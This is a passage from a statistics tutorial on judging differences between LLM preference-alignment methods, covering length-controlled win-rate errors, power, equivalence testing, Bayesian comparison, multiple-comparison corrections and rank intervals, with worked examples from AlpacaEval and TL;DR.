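Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with eight alignment methods under the same conditions and reported standard errors for each method's raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates. Multiplying a standard error by √805, or about 28.4, gives the standard deviation of the values that were averaged. For IPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the raw error of 1.26 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 36 points for the verdicts, and the LC error of 0.83 corresponds to about 24 points for the predictions. The predictions therefore had less than half the variance of the verdicts.

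On Mistral 7B, four methods have LC errors between 0.06 and 0.15 and raw errors between 1.17 and 1.31. If the LC errors were computed with SE_LC, the predictions for IPO had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points around an average of 24.52%. The regression would then have given every prompt nearly the same chance of winning, which is close to the extreme case above.

A rough correction rescales the raw standard error to match the LC score. A small change in log-odds moves a win rate p by p(1 − p) times that change, so the approximate LC error is SE_raw × LC(1 − LC)/(raw(1 − raw)), with both win rates as fractions. The approximation still treats the length coefficient as known.

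| Model and method | LC win rate (printed error) | Raw win rate (standard error) | Implied spread of predictions (points) | Approximate LC error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IPO | 28.18 (0.83) | 24.43 (1.26) | 23.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B, IPO | 24.52 (0.06) | 21.80 (1.29) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 23.05 (0.10) | 23.25 (1.31) | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B, NCA | 21.47 (0.13) | 17.74 (1.17) | 3.7 | 1.4 |
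| Mistral 7B, Cal-DPO | 22.48 (0.15) | 18.41 (1.18) | 4.3 | 1.4 |

For IPO on Llama, the correction widens the 95% interval from ±1.6 to ±2.7 points. On Mistral, it changes the conclusion about the gap between IPO and SimPO. With the printed errors, the gap had a z of 12.6. With the corrected errors, z is 0.8 if the two scores are independent and 1.1 if their correlation is 0.5, both far from significant.

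It is unclear why the difficulty term nearly vanished for Mistral. Cross-validation may have chosen a strong penalty that shrank the coefficient towards zero, or the verdicts for these models may have been only weakly related to the leaderboard's difficulty values. The calculation may also contain a mistake. None of these explanations would make 0.06 a believable sampling error for 805 judged comparisons.

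Because θ_b and ψ_b cancel, the regression can also predict how often one model would beat another, which gives another way to judge the size of the gap. If each Mistral model's chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo is the same on every prompt, the LC scores of 24.52% and 23.05% imply that IPO would beat SimPO about 52% of the time. The judge never compared the two, so this estimate assumes that their results against GPT-4 Turbo carry over to a match against each other.

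### A bootstrap that refits the regression

An analyst can get a proper error by repeating the whole calculation on resampled prompts:

1. Draw 805 prompts at random from the 805, with repeats allowed. Keep each prompt's γ value, answer lengths and verdicts together, for every method under comparison.
2. Standardize the length differences again and refit θ, φ and ψ for each method.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the resampled prompts.
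4. Subtract one method's LC score from the other's.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the differences is their standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval.

Using the same resampled prompts for both methods makes this a paired analysis, so nobody has to guess the correlation between their scores.

A resample contains many prompts more than once. If cross-validation puts copies of the same prompt in both the fitting and the checking data, the check becomes too easy and the software may choose too weak a penalty. The analyst can keep copies together or hold the penalty at its original strength, but holding it fixed ignores the uncertainty from choosing it. The procedure also keeps the leaderboard's γ values fixed. Including their error would require resampling the leaderboard's models and repeating the joint regression.

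Analysts can compute the error bar without calling the judge again, because the software saves both answers and the verdict for every prompt. This matters now that OpenAI has shut down the original judge. The software stores preferences on a scale from 1 to 2, so the analyst has to subtract 1 to get the evaluated model's win probability.

### Extrapolating to equal length

Estimating the LC score without relying on the assumed shape of the regression curve requires some answers about as long as the baseline's, on every kind of prompt that matters. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. A method that always writes much longer answers than the baseline violates it, and a better error bar can't make up for the missing data.

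Suppose the evaluated model's answers are so long that the tanh function is about 0.96 on every prompt, and its log-odds of winning are −0.5. A model term of −1 with a length coefficient of 0.52 fits this result, and a model term of −0.5 with no length effect fits it equally well. The first pair gives an LC win rate of 26.9% and the second gives 37.8%. More prompts with similarly long answers would not show which pair is correct, so the choice would depend on the penalty on φ. The penalty favors the small length coefficient, so the LC win rate could still include most of the advantage a method gains from writing long answers on every prompt.

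In less extreme cases, the standard error of the log-odds at equal length grows by a factor of √(1 + (t̄/s_t)²) in a simple approximation without penalties, where t̄ and s_t are the mean and standard deviation of the tanh values. For normally distributed length differences, this factor is about 1.5 when their mean is one standard deviation above zero and about 3.6 when it is two. Penalties reduce this variability but introduce bias, because they pull the length effect towards zero whether or not it is real. A bootstrap that refits the model to each resample would show the extra variability but not the bias.

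Authors could therefore report the distribution of length differences as well as their average. If few answers are close to the baseline's length, they could ask the model for shorter answers and judge those too.

A large length correction suggests that extrapolation may be a problem. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compares alignment methods against an older baseline, text-davinci-003. Most of the methods improved the raw win rate, but many also lowered the LC win rate. The best method, APO-hinge-zero, scored about 36% raw and 17% with length control, which means the regression estimated that length multiplied this model's odds of winning by about 2.7. The paper gives a standard deviation of around 1.7 percentage points for all the models, which matches the binomial standard error of a 36% raw win rate on 805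 prompts. That figure would be a poor guide to the error of the length-controlled score, which depends on such a large adjustment.

It is also unclear whether answers should be compared at equal length. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a judge's preference into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. Their experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through the amount of information. If so, length control may remove some credit for useful content as well as for padding. A user who wants thorough answers could reasonably care more about the raw score.

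### When the two scores disagree

The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, and the direction of the correction usually depends on which side of that figure a model falls. The results in *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a method of the same name with a differently shaped reward, show the pattern:

| Starting model | Method | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
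| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 2,034 | 22.16 | 21.96 | −0.20 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 2,330 | 31.12 | 29.71 | −1.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlphaPO | 2,097 | 34.12 | 33.03 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 1,885 | 36.84 | 39.18 | +2.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 1,759 | 36.90 | 42.05 | +5.15 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaPO | 1,820 | 40.97 | 45.37 | +4.40 |

On Llama, DPO and SimPO are 0.06 points apart on the raw score and 2.87 points apart on the LC score, so nearly all of SimPO's advantage comes from the adjustment for its shorter answers. The table has only one error column for AlpacaEval. Its values for these two methods are 1.40 and 1.42, and their size shows that they are standard errors of the raw win rate. If the LC errors are about as large, the 2.87-point gap has a z of 1.4 if the two methods' scores are independent and 2.0 if their correlation is 0.5. SimPO's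 lead may well be real, but the table doesn't give enough information to establish it.

The two scores can also rank the same pair of methods differently. On Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO led IPO by 1.45 points on the raw win rate but trailed it by 1.47 on the LC win rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO led by 1.19 points on the raw win rate and trailed by 0.53 with length control. None of these four gaps is statistically separable under realistic error estimates, so the reversals may reveal little about the methods. But an author who chose the metric after seeing the results could name either method the winner.

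The public leaderboard had larger reversals between models from different developers. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO and scored on the best of 16 answers to each prompt had a raw win rate of 34.9%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8%. With length control, they scored 30.0% and 30.2%. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and GPT-4's averaged 1,140. The 19-point raw gap is far too large for sampling error to explain, so the choice between raw and LC scores matters more here than any confidence interval.

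## What can be concluded when no difference is found

In the TL;DR summarization test of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the model trained with DPO beat the human summaries on 91.2% of the 500 posts, and the model trained with IPO did so on 91.4%. If the two scores are independent, the 0.2-point difference has a standard error of 1.78 points and a p-value of 0.91. This p-value supports the statement that the data show no difference, but not that the difference is small or that the methods are the same.

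A large p-value alone cannot rule out that one method is several points better. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a result can be nonsignificant either because no meaningful difference exists or because the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one that exists.

The confidence interval for the difference shows how large a gap the data can rule out. An interval from −0.5 to 0.9 points would rule out any large gap, while an interval from −6.0 to 6.4 points would rule out very little, although both are centered on 0.2 and include zero. For IPO minus DPO, the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 3.7 points.

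A significance test cannot establish that the true difference is exactly zero, because data compatible with zero are also compatible with a difference of 0.01. Researchers often write as if it could. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant test.

Two methods with equal win rates could still behave differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 math problems. The scores were only 0.58 points apart, but one version alone solved about 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. DPO failed to win on 44 of the 500 posts and IPO on 43, so their outcomes could differ on as few as 1 post or as many as 87.

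### Power and the minimum detectable difference

A test's power depends on the size of the true difference. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%.

The derivation takes two steps. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 × SE_diff. Over repeated samples, the observed gap varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of SE_diff. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 × SE_diff, about half the observed gaps fall short of the threshold, so the power is only 50%. For 80% of them to exceed it, the true gap must be a further 0.84 × SE_diff above the threshold:

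minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE_diff = 2.8 × SE_diff

Suppose each method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the scores are independent, SE_diff is 1.84 points and the minimum detectable difference is 5.2 points. A paired analysis with a correlation of 0.5 lowers these to 1.3 and 3.6 points, respectively. That analysis would find a statistically significant difference about 34% of the time if the true gap were 2 points, and about 12% of the time if it were 1 point.

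Solving the formula for the number of prompts gives the sample size needed for a true gap δ:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one prompt)/δ²

Here 7.85 comes from squaring 2.8 before rounding it. Near a 25% win rate, a yes-or-no verdict has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The difference between two verdicts has twice that variance if they are independent, and the same variance if their correlation is 0.5.

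| True gap (points) | Prompts needed, independent scores | Prompts needed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,180 | 590 |
| 3 | 3,270 | 1,640 |
| 2 | 7,360 | 3,680 |
| 1 | 29,400 | 14,700 |

Detecting a 1-point gap in win rate takes about 18 times as many prompts as the 805 in AlpacaEval 2. If using the judge's probabilities lowers the standard error on those 805 prompts to 1.3 points, it takes about 10,700 prompts.

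Miller gives a version of the formula that allows several answers per prompt. In one example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller's arithmetic error in the paired variance affects these figures, and the correct values are about 12.9 and 6.8. The same error affects Miller's estimate that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, which should be 727 under the stated assumptions.

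### Claimed gains and detectable gains

Many published gains are smaller than these detectable differences. On AlpacaEval 2, the largest lead Liu and colleagues found was 1.48 points. AlphaPO led SimPO by 3.3 points on both Mistral and Llama, just under the 3.6 points a paired test could reliably detect. Some gaps are much larger, such as AlphaPO's 11-point lead over DPO on Mistral, so the benchmark can separate some methods. But Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that many papers in this field claim superiority from marginal differences.

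Research on natural language processing had the same problem before chatbots. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that claimed improvements on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, Card and colleagues estimated a minimum detectable difference of 1.62 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63. On the sentiment test SST-2, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. Larger test sets could detect smaller differences. One version of the MNLI test, with nearly 10,000 items, could detect a difference of 0.67 points, which was smaller than the average claimed improvement of 0.97. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had at least 80% power.

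A power calculation requires an assumed true gap in win rate. A gap that would matter in practice, or one that earlier studies make plausible, is a better choice than the gap just observed. Power calculated from the observed gap only restates the p-value, as Card and colleagues explain. For example, a result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, add that researchers often use such calculations to explain away nonsignificant findings.

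### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out differences large enough to matter. The analyst first chooses an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter in practice. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tests the hypothesis that A is better than B by at least m and the hypothesis that B is better than A by at least m. An analyst who rejects both at the 5% level may call the methods equivalent within m.

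Two methods are equivalent within a margin m if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference in win rate lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because the equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each of which leaves 5% in one tail.

The 90% interval for IPO minus DPO is 0.2 ± 1.645 × 1.78, or about −2.7 to 3.1 points. The two methods are therefore equivalent within 5 points (the larger of the two one-sided p-values is 0.004). At a margin of 2 points, the larger p-value is 0.16 and the result is inconclusive, since the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

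A paired analysis might settle whether the two methods are equivalent within the 2-point margin. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about −1.9 to 2.3 points, which is still slightly too wide. Equivalence would require the outcomes to differ on no more than 29 of the 500 posts, which means a correlation of at least about 0.63. The published percentages aren't enough to determine whether this is the case. Counting ties as half a win puts DPO ahead by 0.1 points, so the order of the two methods means little.

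Lakens notes that difference and equivalence tests can also give other combinations of results. For DPO and ASFT, the difference test finds a significant difference, but the equivalence test does not establish equivalence within a 5-point margin, because the 90% interval for DPO's lead runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy in the two languages. Four models had significant differences, but the largest was 4.8 points, well inside the paper's 10-point margin.

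Showing that two methods are equivalent within a given margin takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of that size. Both one-sided tests must reject, so even if the true difference is zero, 80% power requires each test to fail no more than 10% of the time. The smallest usable margin is then (1.645 + 1.28) × SE_diff, or 2.93 × SE_diff, which is 3.8 points for the paired AlpacaEval example. Showing equivalence within 1 point near a 25% win rate would take about 16,100 prompts scored as a win or a loss, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' results, and more if the true difference were not zero.

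Singh provides tables of such sample sizes for accuracy benchmarks, but the sizes are too small. The formula uses 0.84 where Lakens has 1.28, which gives the pair of tests only 60% power. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points for the two compressed models above requires 2,730 problems, but 80% power requires about 3,800.

### Choosing the margin

Whether two models count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of language models that differed in how they route text through their components. Five pairs were equivalent within a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were equivalent within 0.03. An analyst who chose between these margins after seeing the results could report either finding. The 5% error rate holds only if the analyst fixes the margin beforehand.

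A finding of equivalence can depend on the chosen margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a paper on preference training for sound adjustment, reports that a small trained model was equivalent to GPT-4o mini in listeners' ratings. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a 5-point scale, and the margin was 0.25. A margin of 0.2 would not have shown equivalence. The paper's justification for 0.25 is that a common rule, half a standard deviation, would have allowed a wider margin of 0.44.

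Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists and that the margin should reflect the consequences of acting on the result. They suggest asking, for instance, what size of effect would change a decision. Recent papers on language models give various justifications:

- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. This is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters.
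- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7.

Under the second approach, 5 points would be a small difference on the TL;DR test, where DPO raised the win rate from the SFT model's 35.6% to 91.2%. But someone choosing between DPO and IPO has already decided to use preference training, and for that choice, most of the gains that method papers report would count as negligible under a 5-point margin.

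The same margin in percentage points also corresponds to different head-to-head win rates, depending on how often the methods beat the baseline. Under a Bradley-Terry model, if two methods beat the baseline 25% and 27% of the time, the better one would beat the other 52.6% of the time. If they beat the baseline 91.2% and 93.2% of the time, the gap is still 2 points, but the better one would beat the other about 57% of the time. Authors could set the margin as a head-to-head win rate, which makes it easier to judge whether users would notice the difference.

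If there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to examine. This avoids a test with little chance of showing equivalence, but the margin then depends on the researcher's budget and may be larger than the differences that matter. Researchers can also skip the equivalence test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applied a 2-point margin to 1,037 law-school admission questions but not to a separate official test, whose 77 questions were too few for that margin.

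Most equivalence claims are made without a margin. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Researchers who have no margin can still report the interval, so that readers can apply their own. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) similarly recommends that when a safety test detects no change, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed.

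### Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that IPO is better than DPO, which a confidence interval doesn't. The analysis requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the difference before seeing the data. It then updates the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution.

With a flat prior, which favors no size of difference over any other, the posterior for IPO minus DPO is approximately normal, with a mean of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.78. The probability that IPO is better is 54%. The analyst can also define a region of practical equivalence, which serves the same purpose as the margin, and calculate how much of the posterior lies inside it. For a region of ±2 points, the probability is 74% that the difference lies inside, 16% that IPO is better by more than 2 points, and 11% that DPO is better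 by more than 2 points.

*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, recommends this approach and treats classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point. The probability that DPO and IPO differ by that little is only 42%. These figures express an inconclusive result more directly than a p-value of 0.91 does.

The approach still requires judgment. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) notes that the region has no uniquely correct limits. The choice of prior also affects the result. Suppose an analyst expects most well-tuned methods to be nearly equal and uses a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. With the same data, the probability that the difference is within 2 points then rises from 74% to 98%. Most of that confidence comes from the prior,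 so the analyst should report results under more than one prior.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, and one of them can be that the difference is exactly zero. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who generally favors Bayesian methods, rarely uses Bayes factors or p-values. In a reply appended to Lakens's *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), he explains that both measure evidence against a null hypothesis that is irrelevant to the problems he studies. His objection applies well to alignment methods, since different training losses are unlikely to produce exactly equal win rates.

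Lakens argues that equivalence tests let researchers show the absence of a meaningful effect without changing their statistical philosophy. Bayesian methods can also have technical limits. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that one Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no data, designed for small samples, deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

### Exaggerated differences in weak studies

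Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With an SE_diff of 1.3 points, an observed gap must be at least 2.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result overestimates the gap by a factor of at least 2.5. The significant gaps would average about 3.2 points, and roughly 3% of them would favor the worse method. If the true gap is 2 points, the significant gaps would average 3.4 points.

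A statistically significant result can exaggerate the true difference or get its direction wrong. Gelman and Carlin call these magnitude and sign errors. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors become common only below about 10%. At 80% power, the average exaggeration is 12%. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models agree on 90% of 500 test items and the true gap is 2 points. The power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

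If researchers mainly publish methods that beat their rivals significantly on 805 prompts, the published leads will be too large on average, even if every test is done correctly. A later comparison that finds a smaller lead may then be more accurate.

Researchers disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022) argues that they only compare an observed effect with a value the analyst already has good reason to think is correct. Gelman and Carlin accept that the calculation needs such a value and insist that it come from outside the study. Lakens considers the sign-error concept incoherent and would rather teach researchers about the smallest effect that can reach significance. In the AlpacaEval example, that threshold is 2.5 points, and calculating it requires no assumption about the true gap. Both sides agree that selecting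 for significance inflates estimates.

### Choosing between methods that are not separable

A user who must pick a method doesn't need proof that one is better. If two methods are otherwise equivalent, the user can reasonably choose the one with the higher score, because a nonsignificant lead is still weak evidence that the method is better. An author who claims to have improved on DPO needs stronger evidence, since readers may change their practice in response.

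Methods with similar win rates usually differ in other ways. If the interval rules out a large loss in quality, the user can choose by cost, stability or simplicity. SimPO saves memory during training because it needs no reference model, and KTO works without preference pairs. Sensitivity to settings can matter more than small differences in peak scores. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added the scaling constant β to ASFT and tuned it, the method's win rate on TL;DR rose by 43.4 points, while the same change raised ORPO's by 7.0 points. They also found that DPO and IPO did better than the other methods when the earlier SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of the available data.

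A simpler procedure can perform worse, however. ORPO in its original single-stage form had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 24.1% when a separate SFT stage came first. That gap is too large to accept for the sake of simplicity.

When a team is deciding whether to switch to a more convenient method, only a loss in quality matters, so it can use a one-sided non-inferiority test, which requires less evidence than an equivalence test. Suppose the team uses DPO, would find IPO more convenient, and could accept a loss of up to 3 points. The 90% interval for IPO minus DPO runs from −2.7 to 3.1, so the data rule out a loss of 3 points or more at the 5% level. The methods narrowly fail a test of equivalence within 3 points because the upper end exceeds 3, but a possible gain is no reason to reject IPO. This conclusion applies to the two trained models that the judge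 compared, and another training run of either method could give a different result.

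## Comparing many methods at once

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods on TL;DR, which makes 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, each pair would still have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, so 28 tests would produce 1.4 false positives on average.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of tests. Comparing eight methods in pairs takes 28 tests. If these were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the family-wise error rate would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. They are not independent, because each method takes part in seven of them. If luck raises one method's score, it raises that method's lead over all the others, so false positives tend to cluster. For eight equally good methods with equally precise and equally correlated scores, the family-wise error rate is about 51%.

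Comparing the highest score with the lowest is especially misleading. Among eight equally good methods with independent scores, the gap between the top and bottom scores averages 2.85 standard errors of one score, which corresponds to a z of 2.0 for the difference. A typical table of such methods therefore contains a pair that looks significantly different when tested alone.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

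The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/28 = 0.0018, which requires a z of at least 3.12 instead of 1.96. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances of one.

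Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. With 28 comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

In the TL;DR test, the largest gap is between APO-Zero at 92.6% and ASFT at 87.2%. With 500 posts and independent scores, the standard error of the difference is 1.90 points, so z is 2.84 and p is 0.004. That would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but z is below the 3.12 required for 28 comparisons. Six of the 28 pairs have p-values below 0.05 before correction, all involving ASFT, but none is significant after either correction.

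The correlation between the APO-Zero and ASFT scores is unknown, but if it is above about 0.18, a paired test would pass the Bonferroni threshold. The table shows ASFT's deficit against each of the other methods for correlations of 0 and 0.5.

| ASFT compared with | Gap (points) | z at r = 0 | z at r = 0.5 | p at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-Zero | 5.4 | 2.84 | 3.97 | 0.0001 |
| NCA | 4.6 | 2.38 | 3.33 | 0.0009 |
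| SimPO | 4.4 | 2.27 | 3.18 | 0.0015 |
| IPO | 4.2 | 2.15 | 3.02 | 0.0025 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.2 | 2.15 | 3.02 | 0.0025 |
| DPO | 4.0 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 0.0041 |
| ORPO | 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 0.034 |

At r = 0.5, ASFT is separable from APO-Zero, NCA and SimPO under both corrections. Holm's procedure stops at the fourth p-value, 0.0025, which is above its threshold of 0.05/25 = 0.0020.

In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models' MMLU scores, three gaps between adjacent models were not significant after Holm's correction for 36 pairs. The gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the normal approximation gives each a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03 before correction. The correction raised all three p-values to 0.065. They are identical because Holm's procedure never assigns a smaller adjusted p-value to a larger raw one. Chandrahas therefore advises against reading an adjusted p-value as a precise measure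 of the evidence for one pair.

Corrections also reduce power. In the earlier paired AlpacaEval example, the Bonferroni correction for 28 tests raises the minimum detectable difference from 3.6 to 5.2 points.

### Corrections that use the correlation

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, so they are stricter than necessary when the scores are correlated. The Romano-Wolf procedure instead resamples the prompts to estimate how large the biggest z in the family would be by chance. Shaffer's procedure counts how many pairs could still be equal once one pair is found to differ. With eight methods, at most 21 of the other 27 pairs could be equal, which happens when seven methods tie and one differs. The second comparison can therefore use a threshold of 0.05/21 instead of Holm's 0.05/27.

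Arawjo compared corrections for multiple comparisons in simulations with 3 to 20 groups. On yes-or-no data, the family-wise error rate averaged 2.3% for Holm and 3.5% for Romano-Wolf, against a target of 5%. The difference in power was small. Holm separated the best group from every other in 21.9% of simulations, compared with 22.8% for both Romano-Wolf and Shaffer. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, except when a group has fewer than five wins or fewer than five losses, because Romano-Wolf's error rate can then be too high.

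### False discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences that an analyst declares significant. Controlling it at 5% means that, on average, no more than 5% of those differences are false positives. In the usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, the analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the 28 p-values is at most 0.05k/28, then declares the differences with the k smallest p-values significant. This is guaranteed to control the rate when the tests are independent, and under some types of positive dependence.

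For the TL;DR data at r = 0.5, the sixth p-value is 0.0041 and its limit is 0.0107, so this method finds six differences where Holm finds three. At r = 0 it finds none. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a broad search for promising methods when someone will retest the results. A paper that announces one winner needs family-wise control, because that claim could be wrong even if the share of errors across the table is low.

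### Comparing every method only with DPO

Many papers need far fewer than 28 comparisons. Testing whether any of seven newer methods differs from DPO takes only seven, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to z = 2.69. At r = 0.5, the gap between DPO and ASFT has a z of 2.87, so it is significant when correcting for seven tests but not for all 28. At r = 0, its z is 2.04, which is not significant in either case.

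The smaller family is legitimate only if the analyst chose DPO as the reference beforehand. Chandrahas stresses that a correction must cover every comparison the analyst made, including unreported ones. Someone who examines all 28 pairs and reports only the seven most interesting still has to correct for 28 comparisons.

The family may also extend beyond one table. A claim that a method wins "on at least one of three benchmarks" involves 84 pairwise comparisons if a win by any method on any benchmark would have counted, and the threshold rises to a z of about 3.4. Statisticians have no universal rule for where a family ends, but it should include every test that could have produced the claim.

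### Why methods need not form tiers

"Not separable" is not a transitive relation. Method A may be inseparable from B, and B from C, even though A and C are separable. This can happen when the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C are each within the noise, but their sum is not. A table of tests therefore does not reliably sort methods into tiers of equals, though readers often use it that way.

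For example, if the scores are independent, ORPO leads ASFT by 3.0 points (z = 1.50) and trails APO-Zero by 2.4 (z = 1.35), and neither difference is significant. The 5.4-point gap between ASFT and APO-Zero (z = 2.84) is significant as a single test. ASFT and APO-Zero therefore belong in different tiers, but the data don't show which of the two tiers ORPO belongs in.

Overlapping groups represent this correctly. Each group gets a letter, and two methods are separable only if they share no letter. The table groups the TL;DR results this way, assuming r = 0.5 for every pair and using Holm's correction for 28 tests. Its last column gives a range of ranks for each method.

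| Method | Win rate | Groups | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | a | 1 to 7 |
| NCA | 91.8% | a | 1 to 7 |
| SimPO | 91.6% | a | 1 to 7 |
| IPO | 91.4% | a, b | 1 to 8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | a, b | 1 to 8 |
| DPO | 91.2% | a, b | 1 to 8 |
| ORPO | 90.2% | a, b | 1 to 8 |
| ASFT | 87.2% | b | 4 to 8 |

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Each method's range of possible ranks comes from counting the methods that are significantly better or worse than it. If three methods are significantly better than ASFT, its rank can't be better than 4. If one method is significantly worse than APO-Zero, APO-Zero's rank can't be worse than 7. With independent scores, no two methods differ significantly, so every method's range is 1 to 8.

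*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that builds such intervals from simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between scores. The software estimates the correlations between scores, then simulates the largest standardized error across all pairs to set the threshold. For eight equally precise and equally correlated scores, the threshold is a z of 3.03, slightly below Bonferroni's 3.12. The software can also list every method that might be among the best few. For TL;DR at r = 0.5, the list of possible winners would exclude only ASFT of the eight methods.

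A rank interval can be marginal or simultaneous. A marginal 95% interval covers the true rank of one method, named in advance, 95% of the time. Simultaneous 95% intervals cover the true ranks of all the methods together 95% of the time. If ASFT had been the only method of interest in advance, its seven comparisons would form the whole family. At r = 0.5, all seven remain significant after Holm's correction, so its marginal interval contains only rank 8, while its simultaneous interval runs from 4 to 8. A reader who looks up ASFT because it came last needs the simultaneous interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) also warn in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that marginal coverage is not enough when readers select methods after seeing the ranking.

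Bootstrapping the ranks directly works worst when methods are nearly tied, as alignment methods often are. The procedure is to resample the prompts, rank the methods each time, and report the middle 95% of each method's ranks. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini where some models were tied, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while intervals from Holm-corrected tests did so 98% of the time.

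Rank intervals also depend on what the analyst treats as a random sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), 15 models answered MMLU questions from 57 subjects with 100 versions of the prompt. The models had clearly distinct ranks when every answer counted as an independent observation, but when the subjects counted as the sample, the intervals overlapped and three models could each have been fourth. The paper also suggests testing whether differences exceed a margin, such as 2 percentage points, so that tiny but statistically significant gaps do not determine the ranking.

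All of these intervals assume that the analyst fixes the number of prompts in advance and checks the results once. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times as results arrived. Ordinary 5% procedures produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. An analyst who keeps adding prompts until two methods separate also raises the chance of a false finding.

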